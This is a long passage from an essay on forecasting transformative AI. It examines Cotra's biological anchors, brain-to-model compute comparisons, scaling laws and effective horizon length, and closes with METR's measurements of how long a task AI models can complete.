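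Comparing GPT-3 with a human brain by number of connections gives the same ratio as comparing them by FLOP/s only if GPT-3 runs at a particular speed. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, divided among 10^14 synapses, is 10 FLOP/s per synapse. GPT-3 uses two FLOP per parameter for each word, so at five words per second it also uses 10 FLOP/s per parameter, and it is 0.2 percent of a human brain by either measure. At 50 words per second, it is ten times larger by FLOP/s but no more intelligent.

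A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so it can match an animal brain in size but not in computation. Mistral Large 4 has as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, but at five words per second it uses only about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a twentieth of what a mouse brain would need at 10 FLOP/s per synapse. Karnofsky left models of this type out of the comparison in 2021. That was easy to do when the best-known models used all their parameters for every word, but it is a serious gap in a comparison made in 2026.

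### Bees in a maze

Cotra supported her comparison by claiming that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted her study under the name guicost, checked this claim on one of the hardest visual tasks anyone had taught bees.

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture on a wall. It then flew through a hole into the next chamber, where it could see four pictures, each with a tube beside it. The tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. In training, the matching picture was identical to the sample, and each bee collected about 80 rewards over three days. The training set had one picture of each of four kinds: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

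The experimenters then changed the task. They kept the old samples but replaced the four choices with new pictures, so the bee had to pick the one of the same *kind*. Bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Researchers call this a one-shot task because the bee has only one example of each kind to go on. The bees did just as well as they had on identical pictures, even though their training had rewarded only exact matches. Shor suspected that eyesight was holding them back, since from where they made their choice each picture had an effective resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels. (The bees also received sugar for correct choices during the test, so they may have learned a little as they went.)

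For comparison, she picked an image classifier that Lee and colleagues had published in 2019. It sorts 32 by 32 pixel pictures into five categories with 72.8 percent accuracy after one example of each. She estimated that the bees' 60 percent with four choices corresponds to about 55 percent with five, so the classifier did better than the bees, although it was the weakest on the list she consulted. She thought the bees' pictures were probably harder, because the two kinds of flower look alike, and she treated the performances as roughly matched.

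The classifier needs about 20 million FLOP per picture. To get a figure for the bee, Shor took its million neurons and billion synapses and applied Carlsmith's values for human neurons, which gave about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the whole brain. About a third of the brain consists of the mushroom bodies, the regions she held mostly responsible for learning and visual processing. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses

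4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP,

or about 1,000 times as much as the classifier. The five seconds was a guess. The paper implied that a bee spent at most about 30 seconds on a whole visit, and if it really needed only one second to choose, the ratio would fall to 200.

Shor then assumed that a transformative model would likewise need a thousandth of the brain's compute. When she put this assumption into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She didn't fully trust this result and suggested 2045 instead. She also thought the study supported Cotra's approach, because a thousandfold difference isn't much larger than the uncertainty in estimates of brain compute. This is a generous standard, since a comparison that allows a thousandfold error would rule out very few theories.

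Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Shor was comparing a specialised classifier with an animal that does many other things. Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth as well as to sort pictures. They can probably also handle unusual images, such as stylised drawings, that would confuse the classifier. Shor agreed on this point, because other experiments had shown that bees are good with abstract shapes. A bee that lands on the wrong tube may also have recognised the picture but wanted to do something else. For example, it might recognise 90 percent of the pictures and still go to the right tube only 60 percent of the time.

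A transformative model could also be a specialist, but Shah expected transformative work to require a fairly broad understanding of the world. He therefore reduced the advantage by a factor of about 50, which meant that a transformative model would need a twentieth as much compute as a human brain. He called this a wild guess. Carlsmith's work offers a way to check it. He had considered that people might use between 0.3 and 10 percent of the visual cortex to classify an image. If bees use the same share of their mushroom bodies, the advantage falls from 1,000 to between 3 and 100, a range that includes Shah's 20. Shah thought an advantage of 20 would still move the median to about 2045, which Shor had recommended for other reasons.

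Bees learned the task from far fewer examples than the classifier saw in training. It's hard to say how much of this advantage comes from the bees' ability to learn, because evolution may have given them useful knowledge about flowers and landscapes that experimenters can't remove.

### Ranking by total learning

One reader of Shor's post objected that she had compared the compute needed to run a brain and a network, when most of a network's compute goes into training. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, proposed a ranking that avoids this problem. He multiplied the operations a system performs per second by the time it spends learning, and argued that the product predicts how capable and general the system is. For a bee, he counted 10^9 synapses, each working up to 100 times per second, over the 10^6 seconds (about 12 days) that a bee takes to mature, which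 gives 10^17 operations.

| Brain or model | Operations during learning | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^17 | flies, forages, navigates |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | classifies photographs |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | hunts, plays, explores |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | uses tools, plans |
| VPT (2022) | 5 × 10^22 | plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | writes text on most subjects |
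| Human, to age 30 | 10^25 | general intelligence |

GPT-3 has fewer parameters than a mouse has synapses, but in this comparison it ranks above a raven and within a factor of about thirty of a person. Cannell concluded that AI would match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and people between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75 percent chance of general, human-like AI by 2032, which is far earlier than Cotra's median.

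The ranking works best where a network and a part of the brain do the same job. Cannell estimated that the language areas, about a tenth of the human brain, perform roughly 10^24 operations while a person grows up. Training GPT-3 took about a third as many. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose, but it lacked long-term memory and reasoned poorly, and in humans those abilities depend on other parts of the brain. Comparing a language model with the language areas seems fairer than comparing it with a whole animal.

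Comparisons between AI models and whole animals soon become disputes over subjective judgements. OpenAI's program VPT learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video, followed by some trial and error, and can carry out the long series of steps needed to make diamond tools. Cannell placed it between a cat and a raven. He had first written that it played as well as trained people, but withdrew this after an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition called it wildly false. The organiser rated VPT well below a cat, because the game is much less varied than the real world and the program may have memorised common human strategies. Cannell replied that a cat wired into the game could never learn to make a diamond tool, which nobody can test, and that many house cats see little beyond the inside of one house.

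The totals are also uncertain. Cannell's human figure assumes about 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 would lower it to 10^24, within a factor of about three of GPT-3's total. The ranking counts only what an animal learns in its own lifetime. Cannell acknowledged that evolution contributes far more than individual learning in the smallest brains, so a bee's 10^17 probably measures only a minor part of what made it capable.

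He calculated that a company could soon buy the human total of 10^25 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. He didn't expect human-level AI to appear as soon as somebody spent the money, because he thought the software would take time to catch up with the hardware. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a forecaster can always blame a delay on the software.

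### What the models of 2026 show

Under Karnofsky's test, Cotra's framework probably overestimates the model size needed for transformative AI if AI models outperform animals of similar size. They clearly do at language, programming and written reasoning. Mistral Large 4 has about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, and it can write computer programs. GPT-3 had fewer parameters than a mouse has synapses and could already write essays.

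This result is weaker than it sounds, because mice have never had the chance to learn from text. A language model trains on more writing than a person could read in many lifetimes, and nobody knows how well a mouse-sized brain would perform if it trained on the same text.

People are a better comparison than animals, because they do the same tasks as the models. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the leading models complete many tasks that take people hours. The largest AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but if they are anywhere near the size of Mistral Large 4, models with about 1 percent of a person's connections are doing skilled human work. That would suggest Cotra's requirement was too high, at least for this kind of work. She had assumed a model would need to be ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for artificial networks being less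 efficient.

Her estimate may still have been right when she made it. Mistral Large 4 uses fewer than a third as many parameters per word as GPT-3 did, and it is far more capable. Researchers have learned to get more out of each parameter, so the model size needed for a given ability has been falling. Cotra allowed for better methods in her model but expected them to arrive much more slowly than they did. Alexander blames her late median mainly on this, not on the brain comparison. He says that keeping only the version he finds most plausible, a human-sized brain that must plan over hours or days, would barely change the forecast.

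Animals still lead in physical skill. A bee can land on a moving flower and find its way home with a million neurons, and nobody has shown a robot that could live like a mouse in a barn, climbing, digging, finding food and escaping from cats. Part of the reason may be hardware. Cannell pointed out in 2022 that the processors small and cool enough to fit inside a typical robot could read at most a few hundred gigabytes per second from memory, which he compared to a honeybee's brain. At 300 gigabytes per second, a processor can read through a network of 100 billion one-byte parameters only three times a second, which is too slow for a robot to recover from a stumble. A robot could use a larger computer in a data centre instead, but it would have to wait for every answer to travel back.

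On this account, the models that control robots are far smaller than the language models they are compared with, and Moravec would have predicted that robots would be clumsy. This weakness matters less for forecasts of AI that does research on a computer than for forecasts of AI that automates all of science, because many experiments still need a person at a laboratory bench.

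## From the size of a brain to the cost of training

Training compute is easy to calculate for a model that already exists. For GPT-3, it is the 350 billion FLOP for each word or word fragment (a "token") multiplied by the 300 billion tokens of training text, or about 10^23 FLOP. For a model that nobody has built, a forecaster has to estimate both numbers, and the comparison with brains helps with only one of them, the compute for running the model. Cotra estimated the total with this formula:

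training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the runtime compute, meaning the FLOP the model uses in one second of work at human speed.
- H is the effective horizon length, meaning how many of those seconds the model must work before it gets one useful learning signal.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that turn P into the number of learning signals the model needs.

F × H is the compute used for each learning signal, and K × P^α is the number of signals needed. K is a constant that scales this number, and α determines how fast it grows with the parameter count, P. If α were 1, doubling the parameters would double the number of signals, but at Cotra's central value of 0.8 it multiplies the number by only about 1.74.

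"Human speed" matters because a computer can run a model much faster than a person thinks. Epoch AI explains this with reading. A person reads three or four words per second, so one "subjective second" for a language model is however long it takes to process three or four words. Faster hardware shortens the wait but leaves F unchanged. (Adjusting the parameters roughly triples the compute of a real training run. The formula has no separate term for this, but a factor of three makes little difference here.)

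### Filling in the numbers

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She told Filan that the factor of ten combines two adjustments. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which might reduce the requirement by a factor of ten. But the things engineers build tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, by perhaps a factor of a hundred. Eyes resolve more detail than cameras and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but are far more expensive to manufacture. Together, the two adjustments give F = 10^16.

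Cotra then estimated how many parameters a model of that size would have. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, because people speak about 2.5 words per second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, and the model could have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She divided F by about 30 to get P = 3 × 10^14.

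Cotra uses K = 1,700 in a worked example elsewhere in the report. With α = 0.8, P^α is about 3.8 × 10^11, so the model needs 6.5 × 10^14 learning signals, or about two per parameter. Calculating K from GPT-3's size and training data instead gives about 300. The table shows the training compute for both values.

| Effective horizon length | FLOP with K = 1,700 | FLOP with K = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^30 |
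| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 6.5 × 10^33 | 1.1 × 10^33 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 3.6 × 10^37 |

Cotra sorted the possible horizons into short, medium and long, with midpoints of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. At those midpoints, the formula with K = 300 gives 4 × 10^31, 4 × 10^34 and 4 × 10^37 FLOP, while her own medians are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. The numbers differ a little because she combined ranges of possible values for the inputs.

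A FLOP total doesn't determine how long training would take. Filan pointed out that a computer doing 10^20 FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to perform 10^30 FLOP. Cotra replied that more machines would shorten this, because developers can process many examples at once. With 100 million examples, for instance, they can often run 100,000 in parallel and update the model only 1,000 times. She was less sure this would work for the longest horizons. If a single example covers a year of experience, the model would have to process that year thousands of times faster than a human for training to finish in a reasonable time.

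### The six anchors

The formula produces four of Cotra's six estimates. For the other two, she skipped the size of the model and counted the computation in a biological process. She called all six "anchors" because each starts from a biological quantity. She gave each a weight, her probability that it best describes the compute needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight |
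|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, signals within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, signals after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, signals after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, signals typically after a year | 10^38 | 15% |
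| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposed that a person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to reach peak productivity. The calculation is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and was the largest training run of 2019. Cotra thought researchers would need much more than a child does, and moved the median up by a factor of 1,000. (She also ruled out amounts that developers could already afford, which raised the median again, to 10^28.)

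Cotra had several reasons for the factor of 1,000. AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. A model ten times the size of a brain would also need almost ten times as much training data, which raises the total compute nearly a hundredfold. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had found that human inventions use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought training a model was more like making something than running it. Finally, babies may start life with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what a face looks like, which a model would have to learn. These are all reasons for a higher estimate, but none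 gives a factor of exactly 1,000, and Cotra called her choice somewhat arbitrary.

She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. Researchers might build a brain-sized model that learns as efficiently as a baby, or a much smaller model, running at perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, might be enough if it could learn from very quick feedback. She thought such a small model was quite unlikely to be enough. Mistral Large 4, which falls in that range when it works at human speed, hasn't transformed the economy, but it makes the second possibility look more plausible than it did in 2020.

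The evolution anchor covers the case in which researchers have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. The first animals with neurons lived around 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, which are small worms, are alive today, and Cotra assumed that each nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Taking 10^21 such animals as the average population gives

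10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

All the human brains alive today perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s by the same reckoning, which is slightly less than the worms. Large brains have also existed for only a small part of the period, so Cotra left them out. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total as 10^45, but 10^41 is the number in her report.)

Cotra thought engineers could improve on evolution. Populations grow as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and whether an animal survives depends heavily on luck. AI had already done much better than this anchor would suggest. AlphaStar's training used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, so by this standard it should have been no smarter than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

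Even so, she didn't lower the median. She said this was partly to keep the report simple and partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the chemistry inside very simple animals. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon estimate, which seemed odd to her for the most pessimistic anchor. Leaving the median unchanged is hard to defend as an estimate. She adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards for the inefficiency of engineers but made no downward adjustment here for their advantages over evolution, and both decisions favour later dates.

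The genome anchor is a compromise between the two. Evolution searched among genomes rather than setting the strength of every synapse, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes of information, which is enough to grow a brain. Cotra therefore kept F at 10^16 but cut P to 7.5 × 10^8. She assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years, because evolution gets feedback only after an animal has reproduced or failed to. This anchor requires about 30,000 times less compute than the long-horizon anchor.

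Nobody knows how to build a network like this. It would need more than ten million FLOP/s per parameter, while Cotra's range for ordinary networks stops at 1,000. She found it more plausible to use the genome as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long waits for feedback.

Cotra also tested the genome anchor on a smaller problem: training a model, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. If the number of ordinary parameters determines how much data the model needs, training would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it isn't surprising that nobody had done it. If the size of the genome determines it, training would have cost only a few million dollars. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills this quickly, with little success, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against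 the genome anchor. But their lack of success could also mean that they hadn't found the right method yet.

### How much the weights matter

Cotra chose her weights by starting with the anchor that required the most compute and working down. She gave a 90 percent chance that the compute of evolution, or less, would be enough. She could imagine someone defending 75 percent but not 50, because no expert has much basis for saying what a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what is affordable could not do. She gave 80 percent for the long-horizon anchor's compute or less. The medium-horizon anchor got the largest single weight because she expected researchers to find ways of giving feedback sooner, though probably not within minutes. The lifetime anchor got the smallest because every AI system so far had needed many more examples than a person does.

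Cotra told Filan that choosing these weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she tried weighting all the anchors equally, and then using only the three brain-scale networks. Her median date hardly changed in either case, but equal weights changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years a good deal, because the anchor that requires the least compute then counts for much more. The weights therefore matter more to someone preparing for an early arrival than to someone who wants to know the most likely decade.

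The median's stability also doesn't show that it is correct. The anchors lie on both sides of the medium-horizon estimate, so the high and low ones roughly cancel when a forecaster changes the weights evenly. If all the brain-scale anchors are too high because models can be much smaller than brains, reweighting them won't reveal the error. Epoch AI, which developed its Direct Approach as an alternative, complained that Cotra's model had too many free variables and a very broad range of results.

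### How much data a larger model needs

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind changed the standard view of how much data a model should be trained on. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which means α = 1. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Developers still use Chinchilla's ratio as a rule of thumb, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

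At 20 signals per parameter, Cotra's model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 signals. This is about nine times as many as with K = 1,700, and about 50 times as many as with the K that fits GPT-3. Most of the 50-fold increase comes from the higher ratio of signals to parameters. Even at GPT-3's size, 20 signals per parameter is nearly 12 times as much data as OpenAI used. Changing α from 0.8 to 1 adds a factor of about four when scaling from GPT-3's size to brain scale.

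The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked what the result meant for Bio Anchors. Jacob Hilton, a machine learning researcher, answered that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than existing ones, the new exponent makes it ten times more expensive to train and delays the forecast date by a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the result should make the date earlier, since researchers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute.

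nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real world and with Hilton about Cotra's model. Her model fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. If somebody discovers that smaller models with more data work better, the formula still calls for a brain-scale model and now charges more to train it. A real developer would simply train a smaller one. Kokotajlo suggested lowering P to correct for this, which seems right, but the brain comparison gives no guidance on how far to lower it. nostalgebraist also thought the result mattered less than it had first seemed, because Cotra's range for α already included 1 and higher values. Measured against her central value of 0.8, though, the new rule still means the 9-fold to 50-fold increase calculated above.

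Developers have since moved further towards small models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. Training a small model this way costs more than training a larger one to the same quality, but the small model costs less each time somebody uses it, and the savings can exceed the extra cost of training. The Chinchilla ratio is therefore a guide to spending a training budget well, and a model of a given size can keep learning long past it.

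Newer papers disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to several hundred training runs. The Chinchilla formula adds one error from having too few parameters to another from having too little data, treating the two as independent. The researchers found that increasing parameters and data together helps more than this formula predicts, and they added a constant to account for it. The new formula predicts a different best ratio, which matches measured ratios better than the Chinchilla prediction does. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the best ratio falls as models get larger, which would put α below 1, as Cotra had assumed.

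*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports the older rule, drawing partly on the same training runs that Videau and colleagues used. It argues that error falls with the cube root of both model size and data. If the two exponents are equal, the best amount of data is proportional to model size. The dispute is therefore over a small difference between two exponents, which is hard to measure over the available range and matters only in extrapolations far beyond that range.

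Cotra's formula extends this relationship between parameters and data far beyond the training runs behind these results, most of which used less than 10^22 FLOP, a billionth of even her short-horizon median. Videau and colleagues report that their formula and Chinchilla's, fitted to the same data, give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's largest models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that 13 of 24 published sets of scaling experiments failed its test for covering enough different ratios to support extrapolation. Any estimate of the data needed to train a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters therefore deserves little trust, whichever exponent it uses.

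### Which input moves the answer most

Even so, the effective horizon length is a larger source of uncertainty than the data term. Switching between the two values of K changes the training compute by a factor of six, and adopting the Chinchilla ratio changes it by a factor of 9 to 50. The horizon length can change it by a factor of a billion, because Cotra considered values from one second to 32 years and training compute rises in direct proportion. In her report, she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

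She gave Filan a different answer, saying that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important number to get right and horizon length came second. One reason is that brain compute affects every anchor, while horizon length affects only those that use the formula. The formula also counts brain compute nearly twice, because a larger F means more compute per learning signal and more parameters, which need more signals. With α = 0.8, training compute grows as F^1.8, so a brain estimate that is ten times too low makes the training estimate about 63 times too low. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in the training estimate.

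An error of a given size therefore affects the result more if it is in the brain estimate, but the horizon length has the wider range and was harder to narrow down. Carlsmith could count synapses and consult neuroscientists, whereas nobody in 2020 had trained a model on anything like a year-long task. When Cotra discussed timelines with other researchers, she found that much of their disagreement came from different intuitions about how long the horizon would have to be.

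## Why systems master short tasks before long ones

In Cotra's formula, a model that needs an hour per learning signal takes 3,600 times as much compute to train as a model of the same size that needs a second. Developers can therefore afford to train models for short tasks years before they can afford to train them for long ones. At the invented growth rate used earlier, tenfold every three years, the one-hour version becomes affordable almost 11 years after the one-second version. This would explain why AI could label photographs and finish sentences long before it could run a research project.

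Cotra gave Filan several examples of what might count as one signal. A language model gets a signal after every word, based on how well it predicted that word. A program learning StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets a signal for winning or losing. A model learning college mathematics could spend an hour on a problem and then check the answer in the back of the book. At the extreme, evolution gets only one signal from years of an animal's life, which is whether the animal reproduced.

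A long horizon delays feedback, which is a different problem from noisy feedback. If a trainer tells an image classifier whether it was right on only one image in ten, the classifier needs more images, but a computer can process them all at once because no guess depends on the one before. A robot that makes coffee has to walk to the kitchen, start the pot, wait and pour before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The trainer can shorten this horizon by rewarding each correct step, if somebody knows which steps are correct. Cotra expected horizons to grow as developers moved to more realistic tasks. Programs trained on Atari games in 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, while those playing Dota and StarCraft around 2020 took account of the next five to ten minutes.

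A model doesn't always need long-horizon training to do a long task. In Karnofsky's example, a developer could give a model a million attempts at writing a whole essay, or a million attempts at reading a half-finished essay and adding a good next sentence, which would take much less compute. A model that learns to add good sentences can write an essay by repeating the step. The cost of transformative AI depends on whether the hardest scientific work also breaks down into short pieces. The technical reviewers of Bio Anchors found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

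### Cotra's case for long horizons

GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost any subject than any person has read, yet Cotra judged it much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She thought it couldn't learn quickly. To make the economy grow ten times faster, a single model would have to either take over a wide range of jobs, learning each about as fast as a new employee, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. In the second case, it would have to absorb new ideas with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it. Either way, the model would have to learn things its training data didn't cover.

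Models learn slowly through gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and decades of use had not made it dramatically faster. Cotra doubted that researchers could design by hand a replacement that learns as efficiently as a person. She thought they would have to rely on meta-learning, in which slow, ordinary training produces a model with its own faster way of learning.

Finding out which of two models learns better requires a long horizon, because a trainer has to let both of them learn something, and hard skills take time to learn. Dogs, for example, need months to learn to guide blind people or herd sheep. Cotra thought evolution had improved this kind of learning ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. She used the length of a generation as her starting guess for the effective horizon length.

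Generation length is a weak guide, though. Evolution selects only through survival and reproduction, which take a whole lifetime to play out. A trainer who wants a fast learner can test learning directly, with an unfamiliar puzzle every few minutes. Cotra herself called generation length a "naive" default and listed several ways around it.

### How developers might avoid long horizons

People make many long-term decisions through a series of short steps. A company's owner might decide to sell because the offer is good, and judge the offer good because the company would need far more customers to be worth that much. A developer could train a model on single steps like these, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce the final decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. It searched through many possible moves, and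 its network learned to choose the moves the search favoured.

Human judgement can also replace feedback from distant results. If experts know which actions tend to lead to good results, they can reward a model immediately for taking them. Small children likewise brush their teeth because adults approve, without thinking about their teeth at forty. Some skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would eventually solve much larger ones, since following the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to do well on all of them.

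She also pointed out that long-horizon skills may need few examples. For instance, a simulated body might be very hard to control and get its reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all would take a huge number of examples, each with quick feedback. Learning to keep going left would add very little, so it would need few of the 10,000-step examples. If only one example in 10,000 is that long and the rest take about one step, the average horizon is about two steps.

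The answer depends heavily on the mix of short and long tasks. Cotra tried a model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. If the share is 80 percent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20 percent, the average is 4.4 years, which makes training about 150,000 times more expensive. Nobody had measured the share. Cotra initially expected long-horizon training to account for most of the cost but ended up very unsure. She thought developers were more likely to get horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because the shortcuts would take a lot of practical know-how. Karnofsky thought her treatment of horizons definitely erred toward late dates.

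### What they expected from short horizons

Cotra predicted that the first work to be affected would come in short, repetitive pieces. She thought that models trained on short horizons, with methods much like those of 2020, could automate more than 5 percent of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient. In customer service, for example, a developer could train a model on internet text and then on transcripts of recorded calls. The model could then suggest replies to real callers, with a person ready to step in, and the developer could keep improving it using customers' ratings. A call lasts several minutes, but Cotra expected the effective horizon to be much shorter, because much of the difficulty is producing sensible English, which a model learns word by word.

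She expected much the same of programming. Code-completion tools already existed in 2020, and developers could improve them with quick automatic signals, such as whether the code runs and passes its tests. Her list also included scheduling meetings, finding and summarising papers, and fiddly factory work such as tying knots.

Karnofsky described the same stage in terms of thinking time. In his account of Bio Anchors, a model as big as a human brain might soon learn to do anything people can do with about one second of thought. GPT-3 was much smaller, but he thought it already wrote somewhat like a person who spends at most a second on each word. Such a person can chat fluently and answer familiar questions, but will struggle to plan an argument. Cotra likewise expected language models to make more mistakes in the logic of a long story than in its grammar.

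The comparison was fair for GPT-3, but the limit it described no longer applied once developers trained models such as OpenAI's o3 to write out their reasoning at length before answering. These models still produce one word at a time, but they can use thousands of words to try an approach, find an error and start again. This is close to Cotra's idea of building long decisions out of short steps.

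### METR's time horizon

Programming is the best test of how far models have moved beyond short tasks, because METR has measured it for years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person needs; AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

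The METR time horizon measures a model's performance and is separate from the effective horizon length, which describes its training. A developer could train a model only to predict the next word, giving it several training signals per second, and METR might still find that it completes tasks that take people several minutes. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that the developer trained the model on long tasks.

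METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^b),

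where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model reaches 80 percent only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's time horizon on the original set of tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

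Most of the figures below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the series in January with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
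| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or every 89 days counting only models since 2024. It has clearly grown, since the low end of GPT-5's interval is far above the high end of GPT-4's, but the numbers depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35 percent. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the later entries in the table are probably somewhat too high. It warned that such choices matter more as models complete nearly all the available tasks.

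The time measurements are especially weak for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The tasks are also self-contained, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project might need much less time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the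 best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is weaker evidence than a direct measurement because it assumes that a past relationship between test scores and time horizons still holds.

### Transfer from short tasks or training on long ones?

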